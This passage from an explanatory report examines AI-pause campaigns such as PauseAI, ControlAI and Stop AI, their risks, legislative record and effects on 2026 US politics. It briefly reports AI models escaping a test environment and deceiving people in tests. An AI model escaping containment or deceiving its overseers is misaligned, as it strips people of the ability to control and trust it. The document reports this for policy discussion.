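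PauseAI has published its own list of ways it could fail or do harm. Da Rui and Fournes give an early warning sign and a safeguard for each:

| Danger | Early sign | Safeguard | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People think the West would pause alone and let China win | Others quote PauseAI's material to argue for racing | Ask only for a binding treaty; build groups in Asia | Yes |
| People see PauseAI as opposed to technology | Journalists call its members Luddites | Make a positive demand; keep away from general anti-AI groups | Yes, but slowly |
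| Outsiders take over the movement, or it drifts | Local groups depart from the shared message | A charter, a code of conduct and a right to withdraw the name | Yes |
| Violent or law-breaking people attach themselves to it | Any nearby faction supports violence | Break with them publicly | Only if PauseAI acts fast |
| It takes money or attention from better work | Hard to observe | Seek new donors; shrink, merge or hand over work | Yes |

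Da Rui and Fournes do not include party polarisation in their list of dangers, though they discuss it elsewhere. It may be harder to reverse than most of the dangers they list, because no single organisation controls what the parties do.

### Do warnings advertise the product?

Warnings that AI is powerful enough to end the world could convince investors that AI products are worth a lot of money. Several AI ethics researchers raised this objection in 2023. Within days of the March pause letter, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, known for a paper on the harms of language models, replied that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed its sensible proposals. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) collects other criticisms. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the Center for AI Safety's statement "openly regulatory interference", and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service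 Signal, pointed out that some signatories had the power to stop development themselves.

Whittaker's point applies more to that statement than to pause campaigns, because the company heads who signed it weren't asking anyone to pause. But Elon Musk did sign the March letter, and announced his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the technology investor Marc Andreessen divided supporters of AI restrictions into "Baptists", who sincerely fear the technology, and "bootleggers", who expect to profit from rules that keep out competitors. He warned that the bootleggers usually get what they want. His argument applies more to licences and approvals than to a pause, because a pause on only the largest training runs would hurt the largest companies most.

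Warnings may also have encouraged people to build powerful AI, since the argument that AI could become extremely powerful gives ambitious people a reason to want it first. In a 2023 post, Sam Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to speed up the development of human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been partly teasing a critic, and some of these people would probably have built AI anyway.

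Those early warnings reached a small circle of technologists and investors. Today's campaigns mostly address voters and legislators, few of whom could start an AI company. The campaigns could still alarm a government into racing to develop AI, though no one has shown that this has happened.

Campaigners can reply that the industry doesn't act as if their campaigns help it. In August 2025, backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the network would support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and oppose others. This shows that its backers dislike regulation, but a company could dislike regulation and still welcome claims that its product is powerful.

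The companies no longer need campaigners to tell investors this. In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that developers must improve AI more slowly, and Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to it (both quoted in Irreplaceable). Even if early warnings helped start the race, today's campaigns probably add little to it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not support another common complaint, that extinction stories make people care less about present harms.

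### Could a pause become a party issue?

People who know little about an issue often take their views from politicians they already trust. If a pause came to look like a Democratic policy, many Republicans might reject it without considering the argument, and Republican legislators who supported it might lose their seats. Losing Republican support would especially hurt a campaign for a treaty, which the US Senate can approve only by a two-thirds vote.

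Climate campaigners have had this problem. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that AI campaigners must avoid the same outcome "at all costs". His group welcomes people with any worry about AI, as long as they accept its proposals, and tries to use language that appeals to both parties. PauseAI also tries to stay non-partisan. Its February conference in the European Parliament had panellists from four political families.

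The largest American coalition looks much less balanced. None of the 18 partners that Irreplaceable named for its October walkout is recognisably conservative, and they include groups such as Blue Future and Schools Drop ICE. The two senators it quotes in support are Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat. The organisers gained partners with members and protest experience, but a conservative who fears extinction might reasonably feel the walkout wasn't meant for her.

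YouGov had already measured a political divide over AI in September, before the walkout, so the walkout can't have caused it. Majorities in both parties still support safety rules, so regulation isn't yet a partisan cause among voters. A coalition like Irreplaceable's could make it one, and a campaign that wants a treaty would need to find conservative partners before that happens.

### Do other complaints about AI take over?

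A movement that recruits people with many different grievances may end up campaigning for something its founders didn't want. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued in September 2025 that this would happen to a mass AI safety movement. He expected it to be taken over by simplistic slogans and end up supporting unworkable proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that badly informed people would overwhelm any alliance with broader anti-AI groups. He gave data centres' water use as an example of an issue the two sides can't agree on.

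The founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other AI issues, and he called the risk of becoming "an anti-AI vehicle" a real one. His estimate is an impression of one national group, not a survey result. He says that the group focuses on extinction when it talks to politicians and journalists, and that when someone raises data centres, it sticks to the facts and returns to the main point. A reader welcomed this approach and said it was quite different from what he had seen of PauseAI in Britain.

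Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, from October 2026, shows how members' worries differ. It profiles Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who put her astrophysics degree on hold because she thinks AI could wipe out humanity within two years. She says she isn't against technology and sees AI's potential. The article also covers artists angry about companies using their work, workers who fear for their jobs, and the environmental cost of data centres. Companies or governments could settle many of those complaints without a pause.

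Recruits' priorities can also shift towards extinction risk. After the London march that PauseAI shared with Pull The Plug in February 2026, participants held a citizens' assembly. Da Rui and Fournes report that people who had come over present harms came to support a pause of their own accord. However, people who stay for a discussion after a march are probably more open to persuasion than most. By December, Pull The Plug was holding its own march without asking for a pause.

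Companies or officials could take over the demand for a pause even if the movement's members stayed loyal to it. One commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post passed on a worry that others would use the political pressure a movement built up for their own ends, perhaps to entrench the leading AI companies. The commenter cited the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States created in 1887 to regulate the railways. Many critics say the railways came to control it. Another commenter replied that any attempt to regulate AI carries this risk, whether or not it starts with a public campaign.

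PauseAI tries to protect its demand by making it specific enough for members to notice if someone waters it down. It also had a small success in catching a bad idea early, when a volunteer suggested guidelines for investing in AI companies according to how much they add to catastrophic risk. At a meeting of national groups, a former climate campaigner warned within minutes that companies might set up a sham scheme to look responsible, as polluters had done.

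Rules for local groups can't solve every problem of this kind. PauseAI and PauseAI US were separate organisations with almost the same name when they fell out. One commenter argued that the public would credit or blame both for whatever either did, however often they explained the difference. Another, whom Holly Elmore had criticised, said he would never give her group money, though he still recommended it to people who shared its values. So the movement has already lost some goodwill among people who agree with it about the danger.

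### Violence by individuals

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to OpenAI's offices and murder people. Goldman reports that Kirchner had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader in a dispute where he reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence. He was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025 and has always been non-violent.

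On 10 April 2026, somebody attacked Altman's San Francisco home with a Molotov cocktail. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder, according to *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (OPB, 2026). Officers found a manifesto that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors. The accused has pleaded not guilty, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, *The Wall Street Journal*, 2026).

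He had also used the forums of both protest groups. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and says he joined the group's public Discord server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and never had a role in the group. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and gave him a warning. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator then began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. Stop AI says he once asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when the answer was yes.

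Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI panic, told Goldman that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone could come to see attacking them as self-defence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it would be wrong to blame such acts on the existence of campaign groups. He distinguishes people who want to destroy technology from people who want to regulate or pause it, and warns that ignoring their concerns breeds resentment.

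PauseAI argues that peaceful groups make violence less likely, because frightened people would otherwise act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Stop AI's Valerie Sizemore similarly wants to give people "something other than violence to do". An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that if governments held AI companies accountable, fewer people might believe they have no lawful way to pursue a grievance. Experts quoted by Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, think the industry can make people desperate by describing AI as inevitable and disruptive.

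Nobody has tested these explanations, and several could be true at once. Warnings about extinction might push a few unstable people towards violence while organised groups hold others back. One suspect's forum posts can't show which effect is larger, since he may have joined because he was already afraid. Much of the hostility also seems to have other causes. In May, The Soufan Center (2026), which studies extremism, found that most of the violent rhetoric was aimed at data centres, and that activists often directed vitriol at local officials.

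American security agencies now track "anti-tech extremism", according to SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Backlash Grows* (2026). The agencies warn in their reports that widespread use of AI could lead to protests that turn into unrest. Peaceful campaigners might reasonably fear that officials will treat them as suspects.

Within hours of the attack, Altman acknowledged the campaigners' worries, writing that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", but asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). PauseAI UK held its biggest march seven months later, so the attack didn't stop the movement from growing. But it could have put off people who would otherwise have joined, and an attack that killed someone would probably do much more damage.

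### Do radical groups hurt moderate ones?

Some activists break the law without using violence. Wynd Kaufmyn was jailed in August 2026 for locking OpenAI's doors at a Stop AI protest, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026). Researchers call a group a radical flank if its tactics or aims are more extreme than those of the rest of its movement. Such a group could make moderate groups look reasonable by comparison, or make the whole movement look unreasonable.

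Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested whether a radical group affects support for a moderate one in two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants first read about one campaign group, then about a second, moderate group whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers randomly varied whether the first group had moderate or radical aims, and moderate or radical tactics. In the climate experiment, the radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the radical tactics included damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

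Support for the moderate group rose when the other group used radical tactics. In the climate experiment, it averaged 73.2 with radical tactics and 69.3 without them, a difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation. The effect in the animal rights experiment was about the same size. Willingness to attend an event or sign a petition also rose slightly. People seem to have judged the moderate group less radical by comparison and identified with it more.

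Radical groups themselves lost support. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut a group's support from 3.94 to 2.99, and a radical aim cut it from 4.46 to 2.53. So a movement might gain from having a radical group, but few people would want to support that group.

Simpson and colleagues note that their design favoured this result. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which made the contrast obvious. In real life, people may hear about them weeks apart and remember only that both were climate activists. Opponents can also tell the public that the groups are really the same, as critics did with PauseAI after the attack on Altman's home.

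Other studies found partly similar results. For *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed people fake newspaper articles about protests. In a British experiment with 485 people, on protests about a university's sustainable catering, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In an American experiment with 455 people, on protests about fracking, it lowered support for the radicals but didn't raise support for the moderates. In 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking London's M25 motorway. Surveys of 1,415 people before and after suggest that growing awareness of the group increased support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth.

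By contrast, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which tactics such as blocking traffic, damaging property and using inflammatory rhetoric reduced support for the cause itself. The causes included animal rights and Black Lives Matter. Simpson and colleagues tested for damage to the wider cause and found neither damage nor benefit. On this evidence, Stop AI's blockades might slightly help PauseAI recruit but would be unlikely to win new supporters for a pause.

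None of these experiments was about AI, and the public knows far less about AI campaign groups. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, has sought money to test messages about AI.

### Does asking for a pause make milder rules harder to win?

A legislator who associates AI safety with people who want to halt the industry might refuse to meet anyone who proposes safety tests. Companies could also describe every audit as a first step towards a ban. Leicht worries that a popular movement could lead people to associate reasonable organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters".

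PauseAI US, by contrast, expects its demand for a pause to make tests and audits look moderate. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues support neither view. When one group had a radical aim but peaceful tactics, which is roughly PauseAI's position, support for the moderate group hardly changed. Support for the group with the radical aim fell greatly, so PauseAI may lose supporters by demanding a pause without reducing support for groups that want standards.

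Voters also seem able to distinguish a temporary ban from milder rules. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, two-thirds chose guardrails over a temporary ban, so reading about a ban did not turn them against milder rules. Legislators might react differently, because they have to worry about being called extremists.

Case studies give no sign that the 2023 letter did this kind of damage. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of how people challenge AI systems and how companies respond, concludes that the letter didn't bring about a pause but did prompt discussion of regulation and safety audits. The United States and the European Union both adopted new AI rules within about a year and a half of the letter. They might have adopted stronger rules without it, or none, but the demand for a pause didn't prevent milder ones.

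### Would a pause itself make things worse?

The objections so far concern the campaign, but in *AI pause will likely backfire* (September 2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause itself would be dangerous. She thought it would make safety research worse, risk a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and move development to places where developers are less careful.

Her first argument is that researchers learn to make AI safe by testing it, finding faults and correcting them. If a pause stopped anyone from building a system stronger than GPT-4, researchers could test their ideas only on GPT-4 or weaker systems. She points to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and, in her view, produced mostly theory that turned out to be useless or misleading.

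Evidence from the three years since gives both sides some support. Researchers have learned things from newer models that they could not have learned from GPT-4, including how a model might escape a sealed test environment. But that incident also shows that learning from models becomes more dangerous as they improve. A pause today would also leave researchers with much more capable systems to study than a pause in 2023 would have.

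Belrose's second argument concerns computer chips. Most proposals for a pause would stop the training of larger models but not the development of better chips. She assumed that the computing power a given sum buys would continue to double every 2.5 years. After a pause of *t* years, the same money would therefore buy

2^(*t* ÷ 2.5)

times as much computing power, which is 16 times as much after ten years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, companies could train far stronger systems almost immediately, and safety researchers would have little time to find and correct their faults. She calls this a hardware overhang.

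A short pause looks much less risky by the same formula, with an increase of only about 15% after six months. The jump would be larger if companies bought more chips during the pause, and smaller if they bought fewer because they could not use them for larger training runs. Governments could avoid much of the jump by lifting a long pause in stages. Belrose replies that this would only partly solve the problem, and that politicians are unlikely to follow a careful schedule.

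Belrose's third argument in *AI pause will likely backfire (Guest Post)* is that other countries wouldn't join. AI's expected economic and military advantages would tempt each government to stay out of a treaty, or to sign it and cheat. If only Western countries paused, their least cautious researchers could work for laboratories abroad, and governments outside the agreement would try to overtake the West. As those governments caught up, pressure to end the pause would grow. Belrose put the burden of proof on supporters of a pause. One reader replied that the risk of catastrophe had already shifted that burden, but agreed that everything depended on whether other countries would join.

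PauseAI answers that it asks only for an international treaty. Da Rui and Fournes also argue that China may be more willing to sign than Americans assume. In 2024, a Communist Party plenum called for systems to oversee AI safety, and in 2025 an official Chinese framework added loss of control to its list of risks. Leading Chinese scientists have signed international warnings about catastrophic risk. But the Chinese government reportedly plans to spend $295 billion on a network of data centres. A government can worry about AI and still want to lead in it, and PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia to help change that.

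Belrose objects to a worldwide pause as well. She thinks a body powerful enough to enforce one everywhere would greatly increase the risk of permanent global tyranny, which she considers an existential catastrophe in its own right. Campaigners picture a much more limited agency that inspects data centres and tracks specialised chips. How much power it would need depends largely on how many computers it will take to train a dangerous system. Inspectors can find a few enormous data centres without watching ordinary people, but if a roomful of common computers were enough, they would have to watch almost everyone.

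Some supporters of a pause hope to begin in one country and persuade others to follow. Replying to a critic under *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose said that calling a national pause a stop-gap doesn't guarantee that a global one will follow, so supporters need to show that a national pause would be worth having even if it didn't. This is a serious problem for a national bill such as Sanders's, and a bigger one for Michaël Trazzi's request that San Francisco enforce a pause within the city. Companies could comply by moving their staff across the bay, and they already train their largest models in data centres elsewhere.

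## Have the campaigns changed law or company behaviour?

No government has paused frontier AI development. Campaigners have collected legislators' signatures, prompted debates and helped write proposals, and they may have changed how one company tests its models. The frontier AI laws that have passed set safety standards and let development continue. OpenAI twice stopped some of its training in 2026, but no public evidence links either stoppage to campaigning.

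### How opinion reaches policy

Political scientists have found that public opinion often changes policy, though much more on some issues than others. In *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), Paul Burstein reviewed the research and concluded that opinion had an effect in about three-quarters of the cases studied, and a stronger effect on issues the public considered important. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper compared how four countries made rules on company takeovers. When voters paid no attention, managers usually got the rules they wanted, because politicians relied on their expertise and lost nothing by agreeing with them. Managers lost much of this advantage once takeovers became a public controversy.

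Government policy often stays the same even when a large majority wants it changed. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it within four years only about 43% of the time. After the analysis accounted for what wealthy people and interest groups wanted, average citizens' views had almost no separate effect. Critics reply that average and wealthy Americans usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate.

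That criticism doesn't affect the 43% figure. In February 2026, 81% of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred AI guardrails to no regulation, according to the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*. If AI resembled the average issue in the 1981–2002 data, guardrails would still be slightly more likely to fail than to pass.

Experiments suggest that legislators respond when they hear from their own voters. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a proposed tax rebate, then sent local results to a randomly chosen half of the state's lower house. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole found that phone calls from constituents made Michigan legislators about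 12 percentage points more likely to support an anti-bullying bill.

Neither vote required legislators to oppose a powerful industry, so the same number of calls would probably do less for a pause. Still, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support, and the research makes it plausible that the lack of it was a real obstacle. She may also have been declining politely.

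### Signatures from British legislators

lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* is the fullest account of ControlAI's briefings for British legislators. It discloses a conflict of interest. Members of a group that works with ControlAI wrote it, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft.

The campaign started in December 2024 with no contacts in parliament. About three full-time staff held more than 160 meetings in sixteen months and briefed the Prime Minister's office. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign before a meeting, 48.5% later signed its statement. The campaign had 125 supporters by 5 May 2026. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as "more than 125", so recruitment may have slowed.

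The signatures are weak evidence of support for a pause. The supporters endorsed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security and calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It doesn't mention a pause or a ban, so a legislator who wants only safety tests could honestly sign it.

In lgonza's comparison of nine British campaigns, ControlAI ranks at or near the top for speed of recruiting legislators. It gained about 94 supporters a year, compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill. But 32 of ControlAI's supporters sit in the devolved legislatures, and only about half of the other 93 are members of the House of Commons, which has the decisive vote on most British laws. Counting only MPs, ControlAI and Zero Hour each gained about 35 a year, while the People's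 Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, gained 87 in one year. ControlAI's record is still impressive, because few legislators had heard of superintelligence when its campaign began, whereas the other campaigns worked on familiar issues.

A campaign can win signatures and meetings without changing what a government or company does. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion supporting it. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and the bill became law in 2008. Zero Hour has 246 supporters in parliament, but in January 2025 the Commons cut short the debate on its bill.

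ControlAI has moved beyond collecting signatures but has not secured a law. The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but would not halt AI development. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment, but the Commons had not considered it by early May.

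The government has moved much less. Labour promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models, but it had produced no bill by the time Particle.news published *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Urge Binding Controls on Frontier AI*, and officials argued that existing rules already covered AI. By July 2026 a new prime minister had given the AI minister a place at cabinet meetings. Luciana Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed she welcomed this. But she also wants serious investment in British AI, and the minister could use the position either to promote the industry or to restrain it.

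ControlAI mostly briefs backbenchers, while companies talk to ministers. Government records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, Google and DeepMind alone had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry. Meetings don't prove influence, and ministers need to talk to companies they might regulate. But this is how Culpepper would expect an industry to get its way on an issue few voters follow.

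### Pressure from constituents

PauseAI wants legislators to hear from voters as well as experts. People used its email tool, Activoice, to send an estimated 1,000 or more messages in France alone during the campaign about jobs. PauseAI has not published how many politicians changed their position after receiving them.

ControlAI has better figures on this because it also asks the public to write. British subscribers to its mailing list have sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with winning five to ten of the 125 supporters, or one for roughly every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. If each email took a minute, volunteers spent 17 to 33 hours on each of those supporters. Three staff working for sixteen months spent about 65 hours on each of the rest.

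By this rough measure, emails compare well with briefings. But that measure leaves out the work of building a mailing list of 200,000 people, and some of the politicians who got emails might have signed after a briefing alone. The two methods may work best together, since a legislator who has just received 50 emails about AI has more reason to accept a meeting.

Eight members of the European Parliament attended PauseAI's conference there in February 2026, along with aides and journalists. Da Rui and Fournes say it led Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the EU's AI Act through parliament, to suggest restricting development of models beyond certain levels of capability. This is only a suggestion so far, but it is close to PauseAI's demand and comes from someone with real influence over European AI policy.

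PauseAI's best claim to have changed a company's behaviour concerns Google DeepMind. In 2025 PauseAI's British group organised an open letter to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, accusing the company of breaking an international safety pledge. Sixty policymakers signed it. *TIME* covered the letter and revealed that DeepMind had not let the UK government's AI safety institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the company's most advanced models, before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to the next major version, Gemini 3 Pro.

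The letter made a specific criticism, and the change in that area came soon afterwards. Da Rui and Fournes report only the sequence of events, so Google might have planned to provide access anyway. If the letter did help, this suggests that a small group can win a concession by catching a company breaking its word. Letting government scientists test a model is, however, a much smaller concession than stopping work on the next one.

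PauseAI US's *Gov't Action Kit* (2024) acknowledged that volunteers had met dozens of politicians with mixed results, and that no law or executive action had matched PauseAI's proposal. It called the message "a tough, tough sell". Several members of Congress have since proposed strong controls on AI, though they had reasons to act besides campaigners' visits.

### Bills that would stop AI development

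The bill closest to campaigners' demands comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the progressives in the House. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence sets safety rules. Companies would then need approval before releasing advanced systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

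The bill would ban both superintelligence and systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify themselves or help design weapons of mass destruction, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Existing models have deceived people in tests, so depending on how regulators read that clause, the permanent ban might cover systems that the sponsors only meant to pause.

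The bill gave campaigners a public advocate, but Cappelletti judged it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants a deal with China to end the AI race, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban and called for "a more measured approach".

Other bills before Congress would do less:

| Proposal | What it would do | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
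| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until federal rules exist | Unveiled on 23 September 2026, not yet numbered |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Halt AI data centres | Introduced in the Senate on 25 March 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make developers able to shut down powerful systems, and let the government order it | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Set federal rules for frontier AI and override some state laws | Introduced in the House |

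None of the bills has become law. Any that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

The data centre bill has the clearest documented connection to the pause campaigns. Its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes at length from the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause and from the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Legislators were still using the letter's arguments three years after it failed to stop any training. The quotations don't show that the letter persuaded anyone, because legislators often decide what they want first and then look for authorities to cite.

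A recent event was probably more important to the Kill Switch Act than the campaigns were. Its sponsors, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). But Lieu had worried about extinction for years. When ControlAI began its British campaign, he was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk, lgonza says. The incident gave him a chance to act, and he could act quickly because he already knew the argument. PauseAI hopes to prepare many more politicians in the same way.

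### The rules that did pass

California and the European Union have both passed laws on frontier AI. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

People worried about extinction had a direct part in California's AI legislation. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 statement on extinction, co-sponsored SB 1047, and other sponsors of that bill later supported SB 53. But they worked by drafting a bill with a sympathetic state senator, Scott Wiener, and the result regulates training runs without stopping any. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law calling for independent oversight of AI companies, according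 to Cappelletti.

New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, but only after Governor Kathy Hochul pushed to make it more like California's. Transformer, an AI policy publication, said in December 2025 that she was gutting the act. Both states' laws fell short of what the bills' original supporters wanted, perhaps because each governor made the final decision and heard from the industry.

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from their most powerful general-purpose models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group. PauseAI's 2024 proposal would require companies to get permission to train models above the same threshold, whereas the Act only imposes extra duties. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, two years before the pause letter, but negotiators were still deciding how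 to treat general-purpose models in 2023, so the letter and the publicity around ChatGPT could have influenced that part.

Campaigners in America have also had to defend state rules against the federal government. In the summer of 2025, Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes how the plan collapsed within a day, after Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew from a deal to save it. She objected that it left children and artists unprotected, which suggests that worries about present harms did more to defeat it than worries about extinction.

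President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. Six months later, a bipartisan draft bill proposed freezing them for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Supporters of federal standards may therefore have to choose between a national law and stronger rules in a few states.

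### Trump and China

Trump is the biggest obstacle to an American pause. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that whoever wins the race to superintelligence "wins", and that America was far ahead of China and would stay ahead. Sanders told Cappelletti that he thought Trump was mainly concerned about the economic effects of a slowdown.

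Trump has nevertheless discussed the dangers with China's president, Xi Jinping. After the two met in Washington that month, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two leaders talked again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that both countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

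The talks matter to a pause campaign because PauseAI's plan depends on a treaty, and inspectors would need both governments' permission to visit data centres. An incident channel might build some of the trust needed for inspections. But neither government has announced a limit on training, and Trump could support guardrails against accidents or terrorists while still trying to win the AI race. Campaigners can't claim much credit for the talks, since both governments had their own reasons to worry about dangerous AI.

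### What the November elections changed

The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. In its briefing *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the American law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. The briefing describes AI as a newly prominent issue and lists lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, but not extinction, among the topics that candidates of both parties campaigned on.

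It is unclear how many votes AI changed. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision, though these voters could have chosen the same party without it. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI didn't decide most people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. His view fits better with Gallup's late-October survey, in which voters' top priorities were other issues.

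The clearest votes were about data centres, a visible, local issue that people could vote on directly. Gage reports that voters went against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, finds that opposition to data centres also helped shape key races.

Money from supporters and opponents of regulation also flowed into the elections through super PACs, funds that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns but can't give directly to candidates. Gage describes three groups:

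| Group | Main source of money | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Technology investors and OpenAI's president | One federal law that overrides state rules | Lost all three competitive general-election races it chose |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding rules for frontier AI | Its four named Democrats won; four of its five named Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make AI industry money politically toxic | All their targets lost |

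The results do not show a victory for safety campaigners, because Public First's own candidates mostly won if they were Democrats and lost if they were Republicans, as one would expect in such a strong year for Democrats. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The third group's record of 11 targets and 11 defeats counts one senator twice, and nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans.

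AI-focused super PACs that favour regulation spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million for those on the other side. An AI company supplied much of the money for regulation, so this was not a contest between a rich industry and poor campaigners. None of the three groups lists a pause among its aims, and PauseAI's budget is tiny by comparison.

The industry's election losses could still affect legislation. Leading the Future's money was meant to make politicians afraid to regulate. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that AI super PACs were changing tactics before the vote because of the public backlash. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calculates that super PACs backed by the AI and cryptocurrency industries lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. Legislators who see those results have less reason to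 fear an attack from the industry at the next election.

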